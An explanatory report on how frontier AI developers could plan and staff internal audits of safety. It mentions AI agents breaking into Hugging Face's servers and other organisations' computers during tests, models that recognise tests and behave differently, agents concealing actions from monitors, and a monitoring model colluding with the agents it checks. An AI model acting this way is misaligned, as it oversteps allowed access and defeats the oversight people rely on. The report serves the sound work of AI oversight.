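A model-level audit tests whether the developer's evaluations reflect how the model behaves, whether its classifiers withstand determined attackers, and whether training has constrained its dangerous capabilities. This provides the most direct evidence about the danger, but it is also the hardest to get because it requires scarce specialists and access to sensitive material, and it can delay a release. Gomez and colleagues expect this evidence to become outdated fastest, and they doubt that auditors could keep pace with unreleased models that change from week to week. Even a favourable result leaves some risk. A classifier that misses one dangerous request in a thousand will let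 through a hundred out of 100,000, and a model-level audit may not reveal whether anybody would notice them.

A system-level audit tests whether the logs record what they should, whether alerts reach someone who can act, and whether the incident team can shut off access under real conditions. Auditors can borrow established methods from cybersecurity, so they need fewer AI specialists. The findings stay valid longer because companies rebuild their logging and access controls less often than they update their models. But the audit can establish only that the company would detect a jailbreak. It provides little evidence of how often jailbreaks succeed, and it can't settle whether the company should have released the model.

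A governance-level audit addresses that last question by examining who decides, what information they have, and whether anyone can overrule them. The auditors mostly read documents, interview people and follow a decision through the company, so the audit is cheap and causes little disruption. But it can miss failing controls at a company that looks well governed on paper. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but attackers got in through a known vulnerability it had not patched.

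Gomez and colleagues rate governance findings as the slowest to go stale, but they judged this rather than measured it, and the rating may be too optimistic for AI developers. In 2026, Anthropic went from version 3.2 to 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in ten weeks, and the changes affected who sees an unredacted Risk Report. An auditor who had checked those arrangements in May would have had to recheck some of them in July.

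Each layer has blind spots that another can cover, so the obvious choice is to audit all three. This takes the most resources overall, although the auditors can reuse evidence between layers and schedule the work around releases. A smaller team could follow one risk through every layer, which would at least show whether the layers connect.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has eight auditable units for safety. A real developer would have many more, including the safeguards on its public products. The auditors rate each unit from 1 to 5 on impact (how bad a serious failure would be) and on likelihood (how probable such a failure is, given the controls they have evidence for), then multiply the two ratings. Units that score 15 or more get an audit every year, those that score 8 to 14 every two years, and the rest every three years.

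The internal AI agents are models that carry out long tasks inside the company with little supervision. The suppliers' test environments are computer systems, run by outside firms, where the developer's models are tested in ways that should not affect the outside world. The training records are evidence that staff completed their required safety training.

| Auditable unit | Layer | Impact × likelihood | Score | Audit interval | Auditor-days per audit | Days in year one |
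|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Model | 5 × 4 | 20 | 1 year | 150 | 150 |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | System | 5 × 4 | 20 | 1 year | 140 | 140 |
| Incident reporting | System | 4 × 4 | 16 | 1 year | 70 | 70 |
| Suppliers' test environments | System | 4 × 4 | 16 | 1 year | 80 | 80 |
| Model-weight security | System | 5 × 3 | 15 | 1 year | 120 | 120 |
| Release decisions | Governance | 4 × 3 | 12 | 2 years | 60 | 60 |
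| Staff reporting channel | Governance | 3 × 3 | 9 | 2 years | 40 | 0 |
| Training records | Governance | 2 × 3 | 6 | 3 years | 30 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 690 | 620 |

The five annual audits need 560 days. The audit of release decisions is also due in year one, which brings that year's total to 620 days. Audits of the staff reporting channel and the training records are deferred to years two and three, respectively.

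The first year is not unusually heavy. Because release decisions recur, year two needs 600 days and year three needs 650, and the long-run average is exactly 620. The developer therefore could not use temporary help in year one and then return to a much smaller team. These totals cover only safety, so any work on fraud or financial controls would need additional days. A team with fewer than 620 days would have to drop or shrink some of the planned work and tell its board.

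The IIA suggests estimating the days needed for each audit from how complex the work is, how long similar audits took and when the last one was. A new team at an AI developer will have few past audits to draw on, so its first estimates will mostly be guesses, and it should expect to revise them after two or three audits.

### Problems with the scores

The ratings are ordinal numbers, which show order but not how far apart things are. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings wrongly treats the gaps between them as measured amounts. Wolters Kluwer, a software and publishing company, finds this mistake in guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, whose sample table implies that one combination of severity and likelihood is exactly twice as risky as another.

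The mistake can reverse a ranking. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example, taken from earlier work by Cox and colleagues, that rates two fuel leaks under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, so severity decides the result. The ten-pound leak is rated high risk and the one-ounce leak medium. But at five ounces an hour, the one-ounce leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, which is more than five times as much fuel as the other leak.

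The opposite error can occur with rare catastrophes. Suppose the invented developer adds a ninth unit, a control against a very unlikely disaster, with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1. It scores 5, below the training records at 6, so the auditors would look at it once every three years.

Attaching numbers to the ratings shows how wrong this could be. Suppose the five impact ratings stand for losses of $100,000, $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and the five likelihood ratings stand for yearly chances of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. The expected loss (the loss multiplied by its chance) is then $100,000 a year for the rare disaster and $10,000 a year for the training records. The formula ranks the training records higher, even though the disaster's expected loss is ten times as large.

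On scales like these, where each step is a tenfold increase, the auditors should add the ratings instead of multiplying them. The ratings are in effect logarithms, and adding the logarithms of two quantities is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The rare disaster would get 5 + 1 = 6 and the training records 2 + 3 = 5, which is the right order. If the steps for impact were larger than those for likelihood, impact should get more weight than a plain sum gives it.

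Adding has its own problem at the top of the scale, where an impact of 5 has to cover everything from a billion-dollar loss to a pandemic. A company could extend the scale, but then it would need to estimate the chance that its model would help cause a pandemic, and nobody has good data for that. An expected loss calculated from a made-up probability would look more scientific than a score of 5 × 1 but would be no better founded.

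People usually defend scoring by saying that auditors need only a rough order, and this is fairly true for the original eight units. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them gives 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The same five units stay at the top and none change places, although model-weight security now ties with incident reporting and the test environments instead of scoring one point lower. Multiplication would have harmed this plan only if someone had added a rare disaster to the list. That weakness matters because AI developers publish safety frameworks largely because of rare disasters.

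The ratings themselves are a bigger worry for the eight units. Model-weight security scores exactly 15. If the auditors lowered its likelihood from 3 to 2, it would score 10 and move to an audit every second year, which would remove 120 auditor-days from alternate years. A second person should rate any unit near a boundary, particularly if the first rating came from people who would prefer fewer audits.

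The boundaries are also a matter of choice. *Understanding the risk assessment of the internal audit universe*, guidance from the accountancy body ICAS, recommends calibrating the formula to avoid unrealistic results, such as 80% of units scoring high. Five of the invented developer's eight units score high, or 63%. Its chief audit executive could raise the boundary to 16 and save some days, which might be sensible if the old boundary was too cautious. But a young company building dangerous technology could have many high-risk units, and if the chief audit executive moves the boundary to fit the number of auditors, the board will not find out that there are too few.

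Auditing every unit with an impact of 5 each year, however unlikely its failure seems, would fix the worst of this. The invented developer would need no extra audits at first, because all three of its units with an impact of 5 already get annual audits. The rule would also stop audits of the weights from dropping to every second year after a reassuring meeting. A developer with thirty such units might manage only a short annual check on some of them. The IIA also lets auditors depart from a strict reading of the scores, and advises them to document the reasons for their residual risk ratings. This is sensible as long as the board can see when the auditors departed from the formula and in which direction.

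### How often to audit

How often to revise the plan and how often to audit each unit are separate decisions. Revising the plan takes few resources beyond the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues treat an annual plan with scheduled updates, such as quarterly ones, as the minimum for an AI developer. A more ambitious team would reassess risks continuously and change the plan whenever the risks changed. Gomez and colleagues note that between August and November 2025, Anthropic went from reporting cyberattacks that humans directed closely to disclosing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan written that summer could have been badly out of date by winter.

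In the IIA's example audit schedule, high-risk units are audited at least annually or every 12 to 18 months, moderate ones every 19 to 24 months, and low-risk ones every 25 to 36 months or never. The invented developer's intervals are a simplified version of these. Annual audits are easy to schedule and familiar in other industries, but a year is a long time at an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues cite figures from 2024 showing that major models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, three newer models could have come out by December since a January finding about one model's safeguards.

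Quarterly audits would give more current findings, but they are rare even in dangerous industries because a formal audit takes weeks to prepare, carry out and report. Auditing capability evaluations in full every quarter would take the invented developer 600 days, nearly all the time in its plan. Repeated audits make more sense for a limited time after something has gone badly wrong in a unit, to check that the repair still works after the next model arrives.

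An ad hoc review is an unscheduled audit of something that has just become urgent. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one takes six to eight weeks, and expect it to give only limited assurance. They would use it for a newly discovered type of jailbreak, an unexplained gap in the logs, or a release that went ahead without the required approvals. Each review takes auditors away from planned work, so a team that responds to every urgent issue may never finish the audits its board approved.

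In continuous auditing, software tests a control all the time. A program could compare the number of AI agent sessions each day with the number in the monitoring logs and alert the auditors if a tenth were missing. An annual audit might find that gap eleven months late. Continuous auditing also spares staff from repeated requests for documents. However, somebody has to build and maintain the software, check that it works, and secure the sensitive data it collects. Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing the least mature of the options and best suited to system-level controls. It would be little help in judging whether an executive had good reasons to approve a release.

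The invented developer could combine these methods without adding any days. Instead of one 150-day audit of capability evaluations, it could spend 90 days on a full audit and 20 on a short check at each of the next three releases. The full audit would be less thorough than the 150-day one, and the short checks would support only limited conclusions, but the board would hear about each new model within weeks. This seems a good trade for evaluations that change with every model, but one thorough audit is probably better for model-weight security, where the controls change more slowly and a shallow check could easily miss a weakness.

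### The cost to safety teams

Schuett expects internal audit to cause friction, and much of it would fall on the people who work on safety. They would have to give interviews, find documents, demonstrate their systems and then report their progress in fixing whatever the auditors found. The few employees who can explain the capability evaluations are also the ones who run them.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the audited team's time an audit takes at an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues rate the demand as high for model-level audits, medium for system-level and low for governance-level, but give no hours. As a rough guess, suppose that every two auditor-days take up one day of the audited team's time. The 150-day audit of capability evaluations would then take 75 days of the evaluation team's time. A team of six people who each work 220 days a year would lose just under 6% of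 its time. Four full audits a year would take about 23%, which would be hard to justify for a team already rushing to test the next model.

So the objection is strong against frequent audits of everything, and much weaker against a single audit a year. Its strength also depends on what the audit delays. If the auditors hold up a release because the evidence for its safeguards is thin, that delay is a large part of the audit's purpose. If their interviews keep an engineer from repairing a known vulnerability, the audit makes the company less safe for a while. Auditors can reduce the second kind of delay by staying away from a team in the weeks before a release, unless they are auditing the release itself, and by using evidence the team has already produced for an outside evaluator.

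The chief audit executive could also ask each team to record the hours an audit takes. The board could then weigh those hours against the findings and refer to them in later arguments about the friction audits cause.

### When the plan has to change

In 2026, developers disclosed that AI models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests, in some cases because somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

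In this example, the news arrives in July, and the invented developer has scheduled its audit of suppliers' test environments for the last quarter. The incidents happened at other companies, but the developer uses similar tests, so its auditors raise both ratings from 4 to 5, and the score rises from 16 to 25. The audit interval stays the same because the developer already audits the unit every year. A chief audit executive who relied on the formula alone would leave the plan unchanged.

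The auditors should start now rather than in the autumn, and they should widen the audit's scope. They might have planned to check only whether the suppliers' contracts require isolated test environments. They also need to find out whether a model in those environments can reach the internet, who checks the configuration before each test, whether anyone watches the traffic while the test runs, and who has the authority to stop it. If a contract gives the developer no right to audit the supplier, the auditors may have to rely on the supplier's answers until the developer can renegotiate.

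The incidents could also reveal a gap in the audit universe. The invented developer's list includes suppliers' test environments but not its own. The auditors would need to add an entry for these, and because the company is probably running tests in them this week, they should do an ad hoc review now rather than wait for next year's plan. They might also briefly revisit the monitoring of internal AI agents, because an audit in the spring could have confirmed that the monitoring covers agents doing ordinary work without checking whether it covers models under test.

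Two auditors working full time for six to eight weeks would need 60 to 80 auditor-days for the ad hoc review. The 620 days include no reserve for this, so the new work has to displace something. According to the IIA, chief audit executives often hold back part of the plan for later requests, and an AI developer has more reason than most to do so. Dropping the audit of release decisions would free 60 days, and it has the lowest score of the audits due that year. But the incidents raise questions about who approves risky tests and on what evidence, and an audit of release decisions might well examine the same people. The chief audit executive could instead ask the board for extra days, or take some from several audits and accept weaker conclusions from each.

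The board and the chief audit executive could agree in advance which events justify this much disruption: an incident at the developer or one of its suppliers, an incident elsewhere that involves a control the developer also uses, a model that crosses a capability threshold, or a release without the required approvals. Smaller developments could wait for the quarterly update. Standard 9.4 does not define a significant change to the plan, but postponing the only audit of release decisions by a year would surely qualify, and the board would have to approve it.

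## Who does the audits and to whom they answer

The invented developer's plan needs about 620 auditor-days a year, and its board must decide who will supply them. The company could employ all the auditors itself or hire an outside firm for the whole job. It could also co-source, which means an in-house team runs the plan and brings in specialists for particular audits.

### In-house, co-sourced and outsourced audit

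In-house auditors learn how the company's safety processes work in practice, and they can check over several years whether a fix has lasted. Sensitive material stays under the company's own security controls. But a new team takes a long time to build, and outsiders may doubt a clean report from the company's own employees.

An outside firm can start sooner, because it already has staff, a working method and experience of reporting to boards. Gomez and colleagues cite surveys in which stakeholders trusted external assurance more. But the firm would not know the developer's systems, and the developer would have to show it material that few employees are allowed to see. If the developer held that material back, the auditors could check much less. Some firms also sell consultancy, and may hesitate to criticise a client that could buy more of it.

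The table gives the ratings from Gomez and colleagues for the risks of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Risk to independence or credibility | Risk of missing expertise | Security risk | Risk of high cost or rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

Co-sourcing does best in three of the four columns. However, the ratings are judgements, and they assume that someone manages the arrangement well. If an outside specialist thinks the classifier is weak and the in-house team disagrees, the board needs to know whose conclusion it is reading. The contract should settle that before the audit starts.

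Co-sourcing can also limit what outsiders see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about the report's assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence. The reliability of such a review depends on the accuracy of those answers. In a co-sourced audit, in-house auditors could check the answers against the evidence while outsiders judged the reasoning.

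Monzo, a British online bank, has used all three arrangements. It fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing, and had a largely in-house function by 2024. This order is sensible for a young company, which can buy outside expertise while it learns what it needs and hires its own staff. But an AI developer that began in 2026 and followed Monzo's timetable would not have a mostly in-house team until 2032. Monzo could also hire people who had audited other banks, whereas hardly anyone has audited a frontier AI developer. Sharing a model's weights is also more dangerous than sharing a bank's records.

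An AI developer would probably do better to start with a mix of in-house and outside auditors, by hiring a chief audit executive who then buys in the skills the team lacks. Gomez and colleagues also consider this the most flexible arrangement. The invented developer might use outside specialists for the 150 days of work on capability evaluations (24% of the first year's total) and keep the audit of model-weight security entirely in-house.

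### The skills an audit of AI safety needs

Standard 3.1 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) allows auditors to take on only work for which they have or can attain the necessary competence. No single auditor needs all the skills the work requires, but the team as a whole must have or obtain them.

Audits of capability evaluations need someone who can tell whether the testers elicited the model's full capabilities, and whether the model might have behaved differently because it recognised a test. Audits of logging and access controls need people who know computer security. Every audit needs someone who can choose a fair sample of records, interview a reluctant executive and write a finding that can be defended if challenged.

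The invented developer's plan gives a rough idea of how scarce these people would be. Of its 620 days, 150 are for model-level work and 410 are for system-level audits, which need fewer AI specialists. This split probably understates the shortage, because the system-level total includes 140 days on the monitoring of internal AI agents and 80 on suppliers' test environments, and these audits may need specialists too. An auditor who doesn't understand how an agent might conceal what it is doing could approve a monitor that misses it. If both audits need AI specialists, specialist work rises to 370 days, or 60% of the plan.

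Schuett recommends finding such people through a mix of training professional auditors in AI and training AI governance experts in auditing. For capability evaluations, it is probably quicker to teach auditing to an AI researcher, because textbooks and standards explain how to audit, while much of the skill of evaluating models is still informal. Either way, the recruits would have to invent part of their method. Schuett found no established methodology for internal audits of frontier AI, and he expects any that appears to become outdated quickly.

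### When staff audit what they built

The researchers most worth recruiting as auditors may have built the controls that need auditing. Under Standard 2.2, the IIA presumes that auditors' objectivity is impaired if they give assurance on an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. An engineer who moved from the classifier team to internal audit in March 2027 could not audit the classifier before March 2028, but she could audit model-weight security immediately if she had never been responsible for it.

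After the 12 months, auditors must still refrain from assessing specific activities they were previously responsible for, because the same standard sets no time limit on that rule. If the engineer designed the classifier's basic structure and the company still uses it three years later, somebody else should audit it.

A year is also long enough for an engineer's knowledge to become outdated at a company that releases several major models a year. An outside specialist could audit the classifier during that year, which is another argument for co-sourcing.

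Giving advice can also make auditors less objective. If the audit team helped to write a new release procedure and must later audit it, the chief audit executive has to confirm that the advice does not impair objectivity and assign staff who can still judge the procedure impartially. A team of three may not have anyone who can.

### How a board protects its auditors

Standard 7.1 covers the independence of the internal audit function as a whole. The board must establish a direct reporting relationship with the chief audit executive and authorise that person's appointment and removal, so a chief executive cannot fire the chief audit executive over unwelcome findings without the board's authorisation. The board also approves the function's budget.

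The chief audit executive's pay is less protected than the job itself. The IIA calls for the board to give senior management input on the chief audit executive's performance and pay, so management may still make the decision. A CEO who could not remove the chief audit executive could still cut their bonus. A developer could prevent this by having its audit committee set the pay.

The IIA prefers the chief audit executive to report to the chief executive for day-to-day administration, because that gives the auditors enough rank to challenge other managers. Reporting to the head of research would be a poor choice at an AI developer, since so much of the audit plan concerns research. The chief audit executive must also be able to meet the board without management present. The IIA recommends such meetings at least once a year and considers quarterly ones a leading practice. Quarterly meetings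 let the chief audit executive raise an awkward subject without requesting a special meeting, which would alert management.

The rest of the audit team needs some protection too. The IIA warns against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, the number of findings, or the revenue growth of the activity under review. Young technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, so an auditor with a large shareholding could lose money by writing a finding that delays a release. The developer could pay its auditors only in cash, but it would then have to compete for AI specialists with research teams that offer shares as well.

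### How auditors lose their independence

The guidance to Standard 7.1 lists situations that may impair independence, including managers withholding access to records or staff, trying to narrow a board-approved audit scope, or pressing auditors to change a finding. It also lists budget cuts that leave the audit function unable to fulfil the responsibilities in its charter. A company can present such a cut as a routine saving, and the cut can prevent audits without anyone forbidding them.

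Suppose the invented developer cuts its audit team from 620 days to 400. If its charter promises an audit of every high-risk safety unit each year, which takes 560 days, the team can't keep that promise, and the chief audit executive should report a possible impairment to the board. If the charter promises only "assurance over significant risks", management could argue that 400 days are enough. The board should therefore put a minimum level of coverage in the charter before anyone proposes a cut. Freezing the budget while the company doubles in size can have the same effect as a cut. The IIA's guidance also covers this case, because it treats resource limits that interfere with the audit function's work as undue.

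The chief audit executive must confirm the function's independence to the board at least once a year and report any incident that may have impaired it. This requirement works well against open interference but less well against influence the auditors no longer notice.

### The capture objection

Schuett writes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent, and that every internal audit function struggles with this continually. As evidence, he cites five studies from other settings, the earliest by Stewart and Subramaniam (2010) and the latest by Nordin (2023). He does not use them to estimate how often managers influence auditors or how much this weakens an audit.

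Auditors who report to the board are protected only as far as the board can stand up to management. In 2023, OpenAI's directors reportedly felt that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had withheld important information from them. They fired him, but then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. Schuett warns that many details are not public and that nobody can say what an internal audit function would have changed. Still, an audit leader who watched a board lose such a fight would have reason to wonder how much protection reporting to the board provides.

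Schuett's remedy is to add outside checks while keeping internal audit. This is reasonable if the board would otherwise have only management's account, but less convincing if a captured audit team is worse than none. Schuett notes a concern in the literature on external audit that organisations may care more about being seen to have an audit than about its substance. Directors who believed that independent auditors had checked a safeguard might stop asking their own questions about it.

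Boards can look for signs of capture by comparing draft findings with final versions, asking which audits management tried to postpone, and having an outside assessor review the audit team's work. None of this would catch an auditor who had learned to leave awkward findings out of the draft, so a developer would still need outsiders to examine some of the same safeguards directly.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

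In September 2026, Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, and within a week it had chosen the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will test models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. That access should let them follow decisions about building and releasing models, speak directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

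An embedded evaluator does some of what an internal auditor would do, but they answer to different people. An internal auditor works for the board and can examine any part of the company. An embedded evaluator works under a contract with the company, examines the subjects that the contract covers, and may also report to the public. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. The evaluators also do not appear to have a veto, since the company will continue to train and release models while they work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

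The main objection is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about what would make an embedded evaluator independent. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern such organisations or have "other significant commercial business" with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

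Anthropic could pay Accenture and still meet these conditions, provided the fee did not depend on what Accenture found and the two had no other large dealings. The condition about other business is the hardest to meet for a consulting company that deploys AI for its clients. Even without a separate contract with Anthropic, Accenture would have some interest in its clients' confidence in AI products.

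Anthropic's defence is that the work is too urgent to wait for a better system. It wants pooled or government funding in the long run, and it is discussing a trial with METR that METR would fund itself. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Accenture deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Evaluators with different funding sources would be less likely to share the same bias. But METR's independence is also disputed. AFP reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, while METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

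### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman also promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the division of work:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
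- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, partly to help fix problems.

Goodfire's assignment is the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings. Helping to repair a model is useful, but under the IIA's rules an internal auditor who had done so could not then give the board assurance on the result.

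The assessors will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, but they will have less access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

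The critics have the stronger argument, at least about the promise. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access. The IIA lists restrictions on access to personnel as a possible impairment, so if management put the same limit on internal auditors, the chief audit executive would have to tell the board. Still, thezvi makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* while praising OpenAI's choice of partners and pointing out that nobody forced the company to do this. Apollo is allowed to publish its conclusions and say where OpenAI's redactions weaken them, which is more than most internal auditors can do.

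### The October dismissals

The limits on staff contact are more sensitive because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved outside evaluators. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

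OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a fuller statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, but gives no details.

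The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

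Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may have good reasons to keep the details private. But even if OpenAI is entirely right, the dismissals can frighten the remaining staff, who know that colleagues who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs but don't know exactly what was forbidden.

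Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That did not straightforwardly happen, since OpenAI chose METR as one of its four organisations in November. The approved list of employees may help by making it clear who can talk to an assessor, but it also makes assessors less likely to hear from someone whom management did not expect to have anything to say.

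An internal audit function could have helped here by investigating the alleged breach itself and reporting to the Safety and Security Committee. The directors would then have had an account from someone other than the managers the researchers had criticised. The function could also have given the researchers a way to reach the board.

### How few evaluators there are

METR appears repeatedly in these arrangements. It reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, investigated the Hugging Face attack with fellow safety group Redwood Research, accepted two assessments at OpenAI, and is in talks with Anthropic about embedded evaluation. Skilled evaluators are probably scarce, since several large companies turn to the same few organisations.

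According to thezvi, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, at 220 days a year, that comes to 440 person-days for one assessment of one family of risks. The 150 days that the invented developer set aside for all its capability evaluations may therefore be far too few for work of this depth. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), METR and Redwood had access to OpenAI's offices for six days for the Hugging Face investigation.

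A shortage of evaluators seems to be a bigger constraint than money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $400 million a year between them. Part of that will have to go on training new evaluators. The spending could also make the shortage worse for a while, because internal audit teams and non-profits like METR would be competing with Accenture for the same people.

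### AI models as audit staff

If people are scarce, developers could use AI models for some of the auditing. Schuett notes that internal auditors at other companies already use AI, and that researchers have long studied how one AI system might oversee another. In a related effort, AI developers have tested one another's models. In 2025, Anthropic ran OpenAI's models through long simulated scenarios to see how they handled difficult, high-stakes situations. Its researchers valued comparing notes with other developers because no single team can explore every useful test. A rival can offer new ideas for tests, but it has its own commercial interests, and these evaluations were done for research rather than as audits for a board.

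An AI model could save auditors a lot of time. Suppose it reads the logs of 100,000 sessions by internal AI agents, of which 100 contain a real violation. It catches 90 of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. The auditors then have 1,089 flagged sessions to read, about one in twelve of which contains a violation. At ten minutes per session, this takes about 23 auditor-days. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 2,000, over three times the auditor-days in the invented developer's annual plan.

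But the auditors don't know that the model missed ten violations. If they read a random sample of 500 sessions from those it did not flag, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding one. A better check is to plant violations in the logs. If the auditors secretly add 50 and the model catches 45, its true detection rate for violations of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. This is still weak evidence about violations that nobody thought to plant. A model that recognised the planted ones as a test could also do well on them and badly on the rest.

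If auditors use the developer's own model, it might share the blind spots of the agents it checks, or even cooperate with them, and the engineers who built it could change it at any time. A competitor's model would reduce these problems, but the developer would have to send sensitive logs to a rival unless it could run the model on its own computers. Whichever model they use, the auditors should control its version, instructions and alert threshold. Otherwise, the team under audit could weaken the check without telling them.

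This checking would take up some of the specialists the model was meant to replace. Auditors could still let a model sort logs and match records, with people reading what it flags and regularly testing for what it misses. They should not let it write the conclusion that goes to the board, because directors need to be able to question someone who understands the evidence and hold that person responsible for the answer.

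## What auditors can see and how much they can conclude

Even skilled auditors who report directly to the board can conclude only what their evidence supports. Under the Standards, auditors should have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. Frontier AI developers have good reason to hesitate to grant this access, because some of the material, such as model weights, could help an attacker cause a catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues therefore ask how much access each type of audit needs. They use four categories of information from Homewood and colleagues: structural, procedural, operational and technical.

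### One control and four kinds of evidence

The invented developer's plan includes an audit of how it monitors its internal AI agents, and part of that audit covers logging. The developer claims it logged every agent session from January to June.

Structural information, such as policies, organisation charts and board minutes, describes how a company intends to govern itself. For example, auditors may find a policy that requires a log of every agent session and makes the head of security responsible for it. They can conclude that the policy exists and that someone is responsible for it, but they can't tell whether anyone built the logging system. This material is not very sensitive, so a developer has little excuse for withholding it.

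Procedural information, such as specifications and operating procedures, describes how the company carries out its policies. Once the auditors read that a program copies each agent's commands to a separate server and keeps them for 180 days, they can judge the design. They might notice that the program starts only when staff use the standard launch tool, so it does not log an agent that a researcher starts from her own script. They can already report this gap as a finding. If they see no such gap, they can conclude that logging would work if people and software behaved as the documents describe.

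Operational information comes from interviews, demonstrations and incident records. In a demonstration, an engineer launches an agent and pulls up its log while the auditors watch. The records of twelve past investigations show that investigators found the logs they needed in eleven cases. In the twelfth, somebody had switched logging off to speed up an experiment, which written procedures would not have revealed. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where staff systematically failed to follow the company's documented procedures. However, the demonstration covers only one session, run for an audience, and the incident records cover only sessions that somebody had a reason to investigate.

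Technical information includes the logs themselves, the code and the system configuration. With access to these, auditors can pick 60 sessions at random and check whether each has a complete log. They need to pick the sessions from a list kept outside the logs, such as the records of the scheduler that assigns agents to computers, because a session that was never logged would not appear in the logs. If all 60 sessions have complete logs, the auditors can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the sessions on the list lack one.

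For a company with 200,000 sessions in six months, 5% is 10,000 sessions, and the board may want a tighter limit. The auditors would need about 300 sessions without a gap to lower the limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. A program could match the whole list against the logs, leaving people to read a sample and check that the logs are complete.

A large sample doesn't help if the list it is drawn from is incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Auditors who sampled only customers' chats would have missed this, however many they read. In the logging audit, auditors would make the same mistake if they relied on a scheduler that doesn't cover agents on researchers' own machines.

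### From evidence to a level of assurance

Gomez and colleagues write that reasonable assurance requires a minimum level of access, below which auditors can offer only limited assurance. The minimum depends on the claim. For the claim about logging, the auditors need to understand the system well enough to recognise a failure, and to test sessions they chose themselves from a list they have reason to trust. To do this, they need technical information, and usually some of the other kinds of information to interpret it.

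If the auditors get only the documents, some interviews and 20 logs that the security team picked, they could give limited assurance, because this work might have revealed that the logging system was badly designed or that an engineer had admitted to switching it off. If they see only the policy, they should give no assurance about whether logging worked. They could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention, but reading the policy could not have revealed a failure.

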